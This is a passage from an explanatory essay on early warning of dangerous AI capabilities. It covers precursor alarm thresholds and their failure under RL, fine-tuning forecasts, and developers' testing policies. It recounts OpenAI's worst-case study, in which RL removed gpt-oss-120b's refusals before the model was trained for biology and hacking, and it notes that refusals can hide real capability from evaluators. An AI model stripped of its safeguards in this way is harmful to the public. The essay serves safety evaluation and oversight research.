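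| Control | 30, 1% | 42, 1% | 51, 2% | 56, 2% | 59, 2% |
| RL alone | 30, 1% | 36, 5% | 41, 12% | 45, 21% | 47, 38% |
| Pretraining, then RL from version 2 | 30, 1% | 46, 3% | 53, 13% | 58, 27% | 61, 44% |

A researcher who saw only the pretraining and control runs would sensibly choose a threshold of 60, because it gives no false alarms and, under pretraining, triggers the alarm one version before the target appears. Under RL alone, the alarm never goes off, although the model reaches the target at a precursor score of 45. When RL follows extra pretraining, the alarm comes one version too late.

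No other threshold works for all four runs. The threshold would have to be 41 or lower to give notice under RL alone, but the control run passes 41 at version 2. A separate threshold for RL would not work either, because the combined run already scores 46 when RL begins.

Howe observed a failure of this kind in small networks that learn to recognise handwritten digits. These networks first memorise their training examples and only much later begin to classify new ones correctly. An alarm that combined several measurements gave a median notice of 10,400 steps on ordinary runs. When Howe changed the training procedure in ways that shifted the timing of this improvement, the alarm's notice collapsed because the changes disrupted the measurements that suppressed false alarms. A simpler measure of what the network had learned still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of notice, but it was more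 prone to false alarms elsewhere. None of these changes involved RL.

### Fine-tuning as a forecast

Another approach is to train a weak model briefly on the target task and use the result to predict what stronger models will do without that training. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Charlie Snell and colleagues at Berkeley found that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that more fine-tuning data moves this point further. They described performance as

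performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the pretraining loss and B is the score from guessing. E is the loss at which the ability starts to appear, and A sets how fast performance rises after that. They then fitted a curve for how E depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C come from the fit. Suppose, as a simplified example, that an ability appears at a loss of 2.1 with 5,000 examples and at 2.0 with 500. If each further tenfold cut in data lowers that loss by another 0.1, the ability should appear at a loss of 1.8 in a model that sees only five examples in its prompt.

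Snell and colleagues fitted the curves to models with 3 billion parameters and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value on all four benchmarks. They also predicted that the Llama 2 family would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no model of that size to test the prediction.

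This work treats pretraining as the driver and uses fine-tuning as the measurement. The models differed only in size and amount of pretraining data, and Snell and colleagues warn that the predictions may not transfer to models trained in other ways. Later forecasting work has also focused on pretraining. For example, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that predicts a model's loss on one dataset from its loss on another, for models trained with up to about 20 times as much compute.

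In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters on worked solutions and then with RL, mostly to see whether the score before RL predicts the score after it. For one 8-billion-parameter model trained in many different ways, the score before RL explained only 43% of the variation in the final score. Repeating the same worked solutions many times kept raising the score before RL, but in one family of models it lowered the score afterwards. The loss on worked solutions the model had not seen and pass@k with a large k both predicted the final score much better. A precursor can therefore mislead even when the RL stays the same and only the training before it changes.

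Earlier RL runs can also serve as predictors. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compares improvements on individual problems across separate RL runs from the same pretrained model. The median correlation between runs from different families was 0.50 for one pretrained model and 0.33 for another. A single existing run predicted a new one better than any measurement made before RL. This is of little use for early warning, because the first run on a new pretrained model has no earlier run to predict it, and that first run may produce the dangerous ability.

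No published study appears to have set an alarm on one training method and tested it on the other. Shen and colleagues, in their chess experiment, and Bansal and colleagues came close, since both teams applied RL after different amounts of pretraining. Either team could probably run a first version of the test on data it already has. Shen's team, for example, could set a threshold for pass@16 from the pretraining results and count how often RL produced a high pass@1 without pass@16 crossing that threshold.

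### Estimating the worst case

A developer can also apply the RL itself and observe the result. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and train further. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could modify the model but not build one like it. The researchers used RL to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, then trained separate versions for biology and hacking.

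The biology version could browse the web and was trained on specialist question sets. It scored substantially higher on many tests, but remained below human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Part of the gain came from the model no longer refusing to answer. The released model had scored zero on one test because it always refused, so an evaluator who used that score as a precursor would have mistaken refusal for inability.

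The hacking version trained on 264 security puzzles, but its slight improvement on harder puzzles was smaller than the margin of error. It completed none of the attacks on simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from poor use of time and tools, general skills in which the model had already had extensive training. Targeted RL adds little when the tasks it rewards don't include the missing component.

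OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed these results and concluded that neither version reached "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help with creating a known threat.

Wallace and colleagues varied the RL but kept the pretrained model the same. They made one rough comparison of pretraining, between gpt-oss, for which OpenAI had cut the biology data, and o4-mini, for which it had not. After similar training to reduce refusals, the two models scored about the same on biology, but they may differ in many other ways. The study did not test whether an earlier score would have predicted the results.

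Its estimate of the worst case may also be too low, because a stronger attempt could have produced a more dangerous model. The researchers acknowledge that their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in a real attack.

### When developers have to test again

A precursor can only warn if someone measures it at the right time. Anthropic used to have a separate rule for each way of improving a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full assessment when either of two conditions held:

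- The model had gained at least a factor of four in "effective compute" on automated tests in risky areas. A model gains a factor of four if it performs as well as the earlier one would have after four times as much training compute.
- Six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

Anthropic counted the improvements in calendar time because it had no better measure of their effect, so six months of light fine-tuning counted the same as six months of intensive RL. If two months of RL made a model dangerous, the compute rule could have caught it only if the automated tests covered the dangerous ability. Otherwise, an assessment would have depended on a senior official, who could order one at any time.

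The same policy relied on a precursor. Anthropic considered it enough to show that a model could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours, and inferred from this that the model could not automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The inference is sound only if no training method can produce the research ability without the ability to do those software tasks.

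According to Anthropic's policy history (Anthropic, 2026), its first policy called for a sixfold scaling buffer, but the company could not predict such a buffer with confidence using its methods. In 2024 it judged the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. That reasoning is weaker for a model trained heavily with reinforcement learning, which can produce long plateaus followed by jumps.

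Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, contains neither trigger. Anthropic now commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish the analysis within 30 days.

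These conditions apply however Anthropic trained the model, so there is no need to compare RL compute with pretraining compute. But someone first has to notice that the model is more capable. If Anthropic judged new models mainly by general scores, it could miss a gain in one dangerous skill, just as general scores did not reflect the gain in mathematics that Bansal and colleagues produced with RL.

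Other developers describe the timing of their tests differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to measuring dangerous capabilities during development and before deployment, which covers both pretraining and RL. Google DeepMind's approach is the closest to the alarm in the invented example. Version 2.0 of its framework (2025) called for regular "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold, and for extra tests of any model that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities. The company also describes early-warning evaluations as the core of its later risk assessments, and its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) keeps the aim of identifying dangerous capability levels.

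The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) treats evaluation as part of a general-purpose AI model's entire life cycle. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that developers run lighter tests at "appropriate trigger points" and complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market. Whether the lighter tests would catch a sudden gain from RL depends on when they are run.

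*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI safety non-profit METR, lists nine company policies with terms on how often to evaluate models. Rules about frequency alone are poorly suited to targeted RL because they don't make use of the developer's knowledge of which skill it is about to reward. A more useful rule would require developers to test that skill, and any dangerous ability that depends on it, before and during each new round of RL.

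### Measuring the target directly

Measuring the dangerous ability itself, as Apollo advises, avoids the main weakness of a precursor because the result doesn't depend on how the precursor relates to the ability. It can still give warning before the ability becomes dangerous. In the invented example, an alarm set at 5% success on the target would fire one version early under pretraining, two versions early under RL alone and one version early under both combined. It would not fire in the control run.

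A low threshold like this needs a large test. With 100 problems, a model that succeeds 2% of the time would reach five successes by chance in about one test in 20. With 400 problems, the same model would reach 20 successes less than once in a thousand tests.

Direct tests lose this advantage if the success rate stays near zero and then jumps, or if a realistic test would be too dangerous to run. They also get harder to interpret as models approach a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate an entry-level researcher's work, but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

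Even a clear test result can come late. In August 2026, OpenAI tested a model called Astra before its release. Based on a few days of tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking ability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The tests came in time to inform decisions about release, but the model may already have had the ability by then. The first draft of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, included risk forecasts to gain lead time for safety and security measures.

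The lead time a developer needs depends on its schedule. Suppose it tests every four weeks, takes two weeks to analyse the results and needs six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. A model could cross the alarm threshold just after a test, so the threshold must be at least 12 weeks of training before the dangerous level. If RL can cover that distance in three weeks, neither a direct test nor a precursor will help on this schedule. Pausing training during the analysis and safeguard work would cut the requirement to the four weeks between tests, and testing weekly as well would cut it to one.

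A developer can get earlier warning by running a small version of the planned RL first and measuring the target afterwards. This combines the fine-tuning forecast with the worst-case study, and it tests the driver that the developer is about to use. But the trial has to be long enough. Kang and colleagues point out that the model that improves fastest at the start of RL does not always finish with the best score, and a trial that stops during a plateau would also show nothing. If the trial produces a dangerous model, the developer has to secure it, as OpenAI did by keeping its modified versions of gpt-oss private.

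Precursors remain useful where direct tests find no successes or would be unsafe. A developer could use both and investigate whenever either raises an alarm. This would catch more dangerous models than either method alone, but also raise more false alarms. The developer should set the precursor's threshold using runs with the same kind of training as the model under test. Without such runs, a low precursor score after targeted RL is only weak evidence that the model is safe.
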